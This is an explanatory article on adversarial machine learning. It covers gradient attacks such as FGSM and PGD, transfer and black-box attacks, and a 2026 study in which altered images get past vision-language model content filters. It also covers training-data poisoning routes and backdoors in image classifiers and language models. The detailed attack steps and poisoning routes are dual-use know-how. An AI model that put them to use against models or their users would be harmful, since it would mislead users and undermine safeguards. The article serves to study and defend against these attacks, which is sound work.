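# Security weaknesses of deep learning systems and why they receive less attention than accuracy

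## How can a highly accurate model be insecure?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind most current systems that recognise images, transcribe speech or produce text. Developers train such a system on examples and judge it mainly by its accuracy, the share of ordinary test cases it gets right. Security is a separate property, the system's ability to withstand people who try to make it fail by choosing its inputs, tampering with its training data or querying it for information it should not reveal. A system can be highly accurate on ordinary cases and still have almost no security against these attacks. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies this problem, began with spam filters and now covers image classifiers, malware detectors and chatbots.

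### Training and testing

A deep network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers (3,072 for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer.

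Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start at random values, and a training program runs labelled examples through the network and computes a loss: a number that is small when the network gives the right class a high probability and large when it does not. Calculus supplies the gradient, which tells the program how fast the loss would rise or fall if any one weight moved slightly. The program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch of examples and does the same again, for as long as the loss keeps falling. (An attacker who can see the weights can compute the same slopes for the pixels instead, which is the usual way to find a small change that makes the model err.)

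A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will perform well on new inputs, since a large network can memorise the examples. Developers therefore hold back a test set that the network never sees in training, and report accuracy on that. This accuracy is an estimate of future performance that assumes the training data, the test data and the inputs that arrive after deployment all come from the same probability distribution, as *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) explains. The assumption often fails even without an attacker. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) gives the example of a model with high accuracy on carefully curated photographs and low accuracy on casual snaps from mobile phones. An attacker can violate the assumption deliberately by looking for exactly the inputs that the model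 handles worst.

### An ordinary user and an attacker

A classifier that mislabels 100 of 10,000 test images is 99% accurate. An ordinary user, whose photographs resemble the test set, sees an error about once in 100 inputs. An attacker can search for an error and then reuse it. Finding one by trying ordinary images takes about 100 attempts on average, after which the attacker can send the same image 1,000 times and the model will mislabel it every time. The 99% figure measures accuracy on the mix of inputs in the test set, which can be very different from the inputs an attacker chooses.

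An occasional error hardly matters when a model sorts holiday photographs. But if a malware detector wrongly passes one malicious program, the attacker can send that program to every machine the detector protects, at least until somebody notices.

The 100 known errors are also only the ones in the test set. Training minimises the average loss, as Papernot and colleagues point out, so a model can be badly wrong on rare inputs with little effect on its accuracy. A model could even reach 100% accuracy and still misclassify any number of inputs that the data distribution never produces but an attacker can.

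Passing more ordinary tests does not show that a model is secure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million such trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Random testing can barely distinguish this system from one that never fails, but someone who deliberately searches for the failure may find it.

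An accurate network that withstands random noise can still fail when someone chooses the distortion deliberately. In an early experiment, reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network on a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it got 1.54% of the test digits wrong. They then distorted the digits it had trained on. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, caused no errors. Smaller distortions, with an average size of 0.065, reduced its accuracy to 0% because their direction was computed to make that particular network fail.

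### Average case and worst case

Two formulas express the difference. In them, x is an input, y is its correct label and f(x) is the model's answer. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside the braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over inputs from the distribution (in practice, over the test set).

Accuracy = E[ 1{ f(x) = y } ]

Robust accuracy = E[ 1{ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε } ]

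Here δ is the attacker's change to the input, with one number for each pixel value, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of those numbers, ignoring sign. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. A common choice for small photographs is ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, or about 3% of the range.

An image counts towards accuracy if the model classifies it correctly as it stands, but it counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every change δ within the budget. Since δ = 0 is one of the permitted changes, robust accuracy can never be higher than accuracy. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss E[L(θ, x, y)]. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) applied the worst-case standard to training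 by minimising E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)], the average of the highest loss that any permitted δ can cause on each example.

A network's accuracy and its robust accuracy can be very far apart. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers under attack, lists a conventionally trained network with 94.78% accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In April 2026 the top entry for the 8/255 budget, a network trained to resist attacks, had 93.68% accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Someone who chose between these two networks on accuracy alone would take the one that an attacker can defeat on every image. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recommend plotting performance against attack strength because the curves of two classifiers may cross, so the one that performs better without an attack may perform worse under a weak one.

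Robust accuracy is also much harder to measure. Accuracy takes one run of the model per test image, but exact robust accuracy would require checking every permitted δ. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that this problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. One entry on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 75.28% under the standard set of attacks and 73.10% under a stronger one. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues find that they often understate a model's robustness by a wide margin.

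The definition of robust accuracy has two limits. First, it measures the worst case over changes to each image but averages the results over all images, so an attacker who can also choose the starting image can pick from the roughly 26% that even the leading model gets wrong under attack. Second, the budget covers only small changes to pixel values. Croce and colleagues call resistance to these changes necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker might instead rotate the image or shift its colours.

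### Threat models

Readers can therefore interpret a robust accuracy of 73.71% only if they know what the attacker is allowed to do. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across different threat models, because making a robot fail at its task is a different risk from steering it to an action the attacker chose.

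An attacker may want to make the model give wrong answers (a violation of integrity), make it useless or unreachable for others (availability), or learn something secret about the model or its training data (privacy). *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) formally distinguishes two kinds of attack that aim for wrong answers. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any answer other than the correct label y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, which is harder to achieve but usually more useful to the attacker. For example, a targeted attack could make a driver-assistance system read a stop sign as a specific speed limit, rather than just mistake it for some other object.

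An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box access, where the attacker can see the model's weights, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access is often a generous assumption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks that researchers assume it mainly to test a system against the worst case. But it is sometimes realistic, because companies publish the weights of some models, and Papernot and colleagues observe that a model shipped inside a smartphone app can be reverse engineered.

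Black-box attackers cannot see a model's weights, but they still know something about its training data. Anyone who attacks an animal classifier, for example, knows that it learned from pictures of animals. Biggio and Roli argue that this is enough to collect similar pictures, train a substitute model and prepare attacks on the substitute. Many of those attacks also work on the original, a tendency known as transfer. Keeping the weights secret makes an attack more laborious, but it is a weak defence by itself.

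Capability covers what the attacker can access (the training data, the inputs, the weights, or only a query interface) and what constraints apply to the changes. Altered malware must still run and do harm, and an altered stop sign must still look like a stop sign to people. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot note that if a vandal paints a yield symbol over a stop sign, a model that classifies it as a yield sign is right. The budget ε is a crude way to express such a constraint for images, but everyone can apply it in the same way.

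### The main attacks, by stage

The table sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker intervenes. Most of the categories come from NIST, which treats classification models separately from models that generate text or images. The table covers both kinds together.

| Stage | Attack | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data poisoning | The attacker plants or alters training examples so that the finished model misbehaves. |
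| Training | Backdoor | The attacker plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. |
| Training | Model poisoning | The attacker changes the weights themselves, for instance as the supplier of a ready-made model. |
| Use | Evasion | The attacker alters an input, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong; the result is an adversarial example. |
| Use | Energy-latency attack | The attacker sends inputs that make the model consume unusual amounts of time or power. |
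| Use | Jailbreak | A user words a request so that the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse. |
| Use | Prompt injection | The attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. |
| Queries | Model extraction | The attacker uses the model's answers to recover its weights or design, or to build a working copy. |
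| Queries | Membership inference | The attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. |
| Queries | Training-data extraction | The attacker gets the model to reproduce pieces of the data it learned from. |

The stages overlap in places. A backdoor usually requires the attacker to plant the behaviour during training and then present the trigger when the model is in use. Queries also help with evasion, since a black-box attacker can try a change, observe the output and adjust. None of these attacks requires a flaw in the surrounding software. Stolen passwords and unpatched servers also threaten AI systems, but they belong to conventional computer security.

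### Early history

Research on attacking machine learning systems predates the success of deep learning. Biggio and Roli date the first major work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a linear filter and leave it readable. Such a filter in effect adds up a score for each word. Spammers similarly misspelled suspicious words, padded messages with innocent ones and, from 2005, moved the text into an attached image. When filters began to extract text from images, spammers added visual noise to prevent it. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked more broadly whether machine learning suited hostile settings at all, and sorted attacks into those on training and those on the finished model.

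In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues used gradients to compute inputs that a model would misclassify. Biggio and colleagues worked with linear models, support vector machines and small neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues attacked deep image classifiers, including AlexNet, then one of the best-known networks for recognising objects in photographs. They report finding an adversarial example for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and that many of these examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different data. They had expected a network that recognised objects so well to be stable under changes too slight to see, because such changes cannot turn one object into another.

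## How can a tiny change to an input make an accurate model wrong?

An image is a list of many thousands of numbers, and an attacker can change all of them at once. Each change can be too small to notice, but thousands of changes that push the model's score in the same direction can add up to a large shift. The attacker finds which way to change each pixel by computing the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels instead of the weights.

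### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues ran a slow optimisation for every image they attacked. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. The term ∇ₓ L is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. The attack goes as follows:

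1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Work backwards through the layers to get the slope of the loss for each pixel value.
3. Add ε to every pixel value with a positive slope and subtract ε from every one with a negative slope.
4. Cut off any value that now falls outside the range from darkest to brightest.

The attacker changes every pixel value by the full ε because the budget limits only the largest change, so there is no benefit in changing some values less. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead computes the loss for the desired wrong label and changes the pixel values in the direction that lowers it.

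Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One neural network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On a photograph, shifting each pixel value by about one brightness step changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time.

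### Why small changes add up

The arithmetic is simplest in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker adds a change η to the input x, the score w·x becomes w·x + w·η. If each input can change by at most ε, the second term is largest when every ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight wᵢ. The score then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights, ignoring sign, and n is the number of inputs.

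A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose that every weight has size 0.001 and that ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314. One pixel value can then shift the score by only about 0.00003, but all of them together can shift it by

0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by the same 8/255. Most of the contributions cancel out. The average shift is zero, and the standard deviation is

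0.0314 × 0.001 × √150,528 ≈ 0.012.

The aligned change moves the score 388 times as far as a typical random change (388 is the square root of 150,528), although both alter each pixel by the same amount. If the score is the log-odds that the image shows a cat, the aligned change can lower the model's probability for a cat from 90% to 7%. A typical random change moves the 90% by about 0.1 percentage points.

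Testing with random noise therefore gives almost no information about security. The largest shift from a million random patterns would be only about 0.06, so this classifier could pass a million noise tests and still fail against the first gradient step. The gap between the shifts caused by random noise and by a gradient step also widens as images get larger, provided the weights stay the same size.

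Real models behave similarly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of the digits wrong. It got 99% wrong when the digits were altered using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25. They also added random noise during training to see whether a neural network would learn to resist attacks. The error rates under attack were 86.2% and 90.4% with two kinds of noise, close to the 89.4% without noise.

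### Projected gradient descent

The slopes of a deep network change as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss at first may stop doing so after a while. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. At each step, it moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. *SORA* (2026) uses ten steps of α = 2/255 with ε = 8/255 for one version of the attack. Repeating the attack from different starting points makes it less likely that one unlucky start will hide a weakness.

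The extra steps matter most against networks that already have some resistance. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network they had trained on altered images (adversarial training). Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method and to 45.8% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

They also restarted the attack 100,000 times on individual images. The final losses were all close together, but the altered images were about as far apart as random points within the budget. So a single image has many different adversarial examples around it, most of them about equally harmful. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out rare points with a much higher loss. *SORA* still describes the method as a widely accepted strong attack.

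### Attacking a model without seeing it

Both methods need the model's weights, so a black-box attacker has to rely on transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer in 2013 by splitting 60,000 handwritten digits in half. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third on the second half, then altered test digits until the first network misclassified them all.

The third network got only 5.9% of these digits wrong, compared with 2.4% with random noise of similar size. But when the researchers enlarged the same changes from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1, the third network got 43% wrong and the second got 98% wrong. Random noise of that size caused errors on under 3% of the digits. A change just large enough to make one network err often fails on another, but a somewhat larger change can work even when the two networks share no training examples.

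An attacker who cannot see inside a target model can train a substitute and make it match the target more closely by labelling its training inputs with the target's outputs. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports such an attack on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries to each, inputs altered to fool the substitutes caused errors 96.19% of the time on Amazon's service and 88.94% on Google's.

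The experiment behind those figures was good evidence that hiding a model's weights offers little protection, but it did not defeat a large commercial vision system. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) explains that the researchers created the Amazon classifier themselves by uploading handwritten digits. It was a linear model, and they allowed changes of up to 0.3. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was also meant for customers to train on their own data, unlike Google's ready-made image recogniser.

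An attacker may not need to compute a new change for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single pattern to natural images could make a network misclassify most of them, and that such patterns worked well on other networks too.

### Physical objects

An attacker who alters an image file controls every pixel value. Using a physical object is harder because its appearance changes with the angle, distance and light, which can spoil a finely tuned pattern. Attackers usually simulate many views of the object and average the gradient over them, so that each step favours changes that work in most of those views.

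In 2018, according to Communications of the ACM, a group of undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) 3D-printed a toy turtle that an image classifier consistently labelled as a rifle. They had designed its surface details to fool the classifier from different viewpoints. One of them, Andrew Ilyas, said that until then it had been unclear whether pixel-level tricks could cause problems for real vision systems.

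### Why are networks so sensitive?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, too rare to turn up in a test set but close to every image in it. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this and argued that the cause is near-linearity. In their account, developers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train, so the sum in the worked example applies roughly to a whole deep network.

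A one-step attack that treats the network as linear succeeds, which is some evidence for this. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed an image of a digit by increasing amounts along the gradient direction. The network's scores changed almost linearly and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. They then tested a strongly nonlinear model, whose units respond only to inputs close to particular points. It still got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those answers was only 1.2%.

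Near-linearity might also explain transfer. If different networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, they should make similar mistakes. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misread a digit altered by an attack, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that near-linearity doesn't explain all of the shared mistakes.

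There is also evidence against the linear account. Communications of the ACM's *Learning Securely* reports that three Berkeley researchers found it easy to evade boosted trees, a highly nonlinear kind of model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders. The paper found that an image and its adversarial example lay in different regions, whereas the simplest version of the linear account implies that they should lie in the same one. It also found that the gradient direction crossed more borders than a random direction did.

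The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account. I think that is too strong if neighbouring regions have similar slopes, because a line made of many short segments can still be almost straight. Mądry and colleagues found that the linear approximation often works well when the allowed change to the input is small and gets worse when it is larger.

Near-linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why training gives weight to patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it does so because those patterns help predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is above zero, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful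 if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. Ordinary training encourages a model to use every useful feature, including those that are not robustly useful.

A classifier can be vulnerable even when training works as intended. Suppose one distinguishes cats from dogs using two features. Feature A averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, while feature B averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If both follow independent bell curves, A alone gives the right answer 84% of the time and B alone 98%. The best classifier weights each feature by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 400. A typical cat scores 1 × 1 + 400 × 0.01 = 5. If an attacker lowers both features by 0.02, the score falls to about −3 and the classifier labels the cat a dog. Ignoring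 B would lower accuracy, because B is the better evidence.

Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in real photographs. They took a training image, say of a dog, altered it slightly until a network classified it as a cat, and relabelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, choosing the new labels at random, so the labels looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still classified 43.7% correctly. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the network should have learned nothing useful from them.

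This gives a natural explanation of transfer, because networks trained on similar data will find similar predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

Predictive features don't explain every adversarial example, though. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether adversarial examples made for the original also changed the copies' combined answer. They used the term "bugs" for examples that left this answer almost unchanged, because these exploited blind spots of one particular network. A sizeable share of the successful examples were bugs when the input could be changed only very slightly,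 but most relied on features that the copies shared when larger changes were allowed.

The bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts to examples designed not to transfer, about 86% went back to their original label. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated another of the 2019 experiments. Ilyas and colleagues had filtered the training images to keep mainly robust features, and reported that ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. In the repeated experiment, robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was only 2.0%, against 61.6% with adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the filtered images still contained non-robust features.

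It is also unclear how much these features differ from the ones people use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of familiar things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations from several networks revealed a recognisable frog shape. Some of the patterns may be familiar ones that are too faint, or too obscured by noise, for people to notice.

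A third group of explanations draws on the counterintuitive geometry of spaces with many dimensions. In a ball with 150,528 dimensions, for example, more than 99.9999% of the volume lies within the outermost 0.01% of the radius. Theorists use related facts to argue that, in some such spaces, if a model gets even a small share of inputs wrong, almost every input is close to one of them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a similarly general claim about convolutional networks, which are widely used for images.

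Ilyas and colleagues object that the geometric theories often fail to match practice. The number of dimensions alone cannot make a network fail at a given budget, because the leading network on RobustBench takes the same 3,072 inputs per image as the conventional one and still has a robust accuracy of over 70%. High dimension gives the attacker more small changes to add up, and training determines how much the network responds to them. Nobody has yet worked out how much each cause contributes in a large modern model, or reliably predicted which adversarial examples will transfer.

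### Vision-language models in 2026

In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich used these long-known methods against vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in prose. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes an attacker who has only black-box access to the model. The attacker picks a source image, which people will see, and a target, the image or phrase that the model should respond to instead. Sometimes the attacker also writes the question.

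The attack succeeds if the model's answer serves the attacker's purpose and the exchange looks normal to whoever reads it. When the aim is to get past a content filter, people can still see the forbidden content and only the model misses it. This attack makes the model misread its input, whereas a jailbreak makes it break its rules and a prompt injection makes it follow someone else's instructions. The model answers honestly based on that misreading, so training it to be more honest or to refuse more requests would not help.

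To make the altered image, the researchers used several public models from the CLIP family. These turn images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, with similar lists for similar content. The attack looks for an image x that solves

maximise Σ cos( f(x), f(target) ), subject to ‖x − source‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the public models f and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers ran projected gradient descent for 15,000 steps, mostly with ε = 8/255, and relied on transfer to reach the commercial models. They tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick, along with several image generators.

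| Case study | Altered images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conspiracy theories | Eight photographs of historical events, moved towards the words "fake news" | Models called the event fake in 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 100% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) of answers |
| 2. Unsafe advice | A drug that causes birth defects, moved towards a prenatal supplement | Five of six models called it safe in pregnancy every time; Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a correct warning |
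| 3. Identity manipulation | 90 portraits of public figures, each moved towards another public figure | Models named the attacker's choice in 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 35.6% (Llama), 48.9% (Qwen) and 54.4% (Grok) of cases |
| 4. Filters for explicit images | 100 explicit images, moved towards dolls and teddy bears | Three image generators accepted 70% to 100% of editing requests, after refusing all the originals |
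| 5. Uneven content rules | 100 images of women, moved towards men | Grok's image generator accepted 81% of requests to remove clothing, after refusing all the originals |
| 6. Protection of public figures | 100 images of public figures, moved towards invented faces | Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview accepted 86% of editing requests, after refusing all the originals |
| 7. Product recommendations | A $50 watch, moved towards a luxury watch | All the models tested recommended it over a $440 watch |

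The study's reported range of 22% to 100% combines different outcomes from tests of identity manipulation and of evading filters for explicit images. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the person the attacker had chosen 22% of the time, while Grok's image generator accepted 100% of the explicit images altered to resemble dolls to a model. Making a model fail to recognise someone was much easier than making it name a chosen person, as the four models in the identity test missed the real person in 84% to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were not part of that test because they decline to identify people in photographs, but both named the wrong man every time when shown an altered screenshot of a news report about an actor's death.

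The first case study is harder to interpret. The researchers asked whether the pictured event was real and counted "fake" as a success, but the images had in fact been altered. In another test, the models used visible noise to correctly identify which of two images had been manipulated. Some of the "fake" answers may therefore be responses to the noise rather than to the words "fake news".

The attacks also have practical limits. In the identity test, models almost never named the attacker's choice at ε = 4/255, although changes of that size were enough to make most models disfavor a competitor's watch. Clear text in an image made the attack harder, and the drug packages needed ε = 32/255. The changes can be visible at high resolution, and a long answer may reveal the attack by naming the target. The researchers also picked many of the image pairs by hand. They argue that a real attacker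 could do the same, trying variants in private until one works, so their success rates are a lower bound on the threat.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used no new algorithm. They argue that these attacks remained a curiosity for a decade because little depended on them, and that they have become practical because people now trust models' answers. Anyone could look at a panda and see that a classifier was wrong to label it a gibbon, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a mushroom is safe to eat usually cannot check the answer by looking. In one of the tests, Grok answered that a death cap in an altered photograph was safe to eat. The researchers did not measure how many people would believe such an answer. Their argument does explain why the changes now need to be hard to see. An attacker can often defeat a camera with a sticker, but to mislead the person reading the answer, the attacker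 needs a picture that still looks ordinary.

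## What can an attacker do through the training data or by questioning the model?

The attacks in the previous section alter the inputs to a trained model. An attacker can also act earlier, by poisoning the data the model will learn from. In other attacks, the attacker only sends the model queries and uses the answers to copy it or to find out what its training data contained.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

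Crude poisoning, such as adding thousands of mislabelled pictures, makes a classifier worse at its ordinary job, and the developer sees this in the test results. A backdoor avoids the problem, because the model misbehaves only when an input contains a chosen trigger. For an image classifier, it works like this:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small bright mark in one corner, and a wrong answer.
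2. The attacker copies some training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the wrong label and puts them into the training set.
3. The developer trains the network as usual. On the clean images, the loss falls when the network relies on the usual visual patterns. On the altered copies those patterns point to the wrong label, and only the trigger predicts the planted one, so the gradient strengthens whatever weights respond to the trigger.
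4. Once the model is in use, the attacker presents an input that contains the trigger.

A linear classifier shows why ordinary testing misses this. Suppose its score is w·x + v·t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. Suppose also that w·x always lies between −5 and 5, and that poisoning has raised v from 0 to 20. On every clean test image t is 0, so the answers, and therefore the accuracy, are exactly what they would be without the backdoor. When t is 1, the extra 20 points decide the answer whatever the image shows. (In a deep network the planted examples also disturb the other weights a little, so clean accuracy may shift slightly.)

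A tester who suspects a backdoor still has to guess the trigger. Even if it is only six lower-case letters, there are about 309 million possibilities.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration with handwritten digits. Their trigger was a small mark in the bottom right corner, where ordinary digit images are always dark. They trained a network to label any marked digit as the next digit up, and it did so more than 99% of the time. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on clean data. Some filters in its first layer had learned to detect the mark.

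They then put backdoors into a system that finds and classifies American traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. Depending on the sticker, the system classified 90% to 94% of the marked stop signs as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on signs without stickers was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the version without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The system classified the sign in the photograph as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

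Retraining did not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a poisoned network on clean Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of clean test signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a network that had never been poisoned. With the trigger present, the poisoned network's accuracy dropped to 61.6%. Anyone who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it may therefore inherit a backdoor.

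### Getting poison into other people's data

In those experiments, the attacker ran the original training. An outsider has to get material into data that somebody else collects, which most earlier researchers assumed was possible. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could do this.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes long after the people who made the list looked at them. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can choose which picture the address returns. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In the ten datasets they studied, an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of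 the images, depending on the dataset. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors by poisoning 0.01% of a dataset, but the attacker in those experiments could also choose the captions, which buying a domain name does not allow.

An attacker can also corrupt training data by making false edits to Wikipedia just before one of the periodic snapshots that developers train on. Volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average, but an edit captured in a snapshot stays in it permanently. The snapshot schedule is predictable enough to make this practical. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

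Both weaknesses have partial fixes. Six of the ten datasets now come with cryptographic checks that reveal whether a downloaded file differs from the original, though these checks also reject pictures that have only been resized. Snapshots could take articles in random order, or wait for moderators to finish their work. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

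Language models learn mostly from crawls of the open web, where an attacker can write on pages that belong to other people. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in a comment section would end up in a training set. They posted nothing online. Instead they replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages and put the copies through the cleaning steps used for an open model. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the language and quality filters. The chance of success per page is therefore

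0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or roughly one in 750. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting, although their simulation leaves out moderators who would delete the comments. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route, because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers save.

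### Does a larger model need more poison?

The number 250 comes from a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. Developers train larger models on more text, typically about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model). If the required share were 0.1%, an attacker would need to control 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million for one with 13 billion, so larger models would be harder to poison.

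In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and their training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers compared the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

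The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. One possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the dilution.

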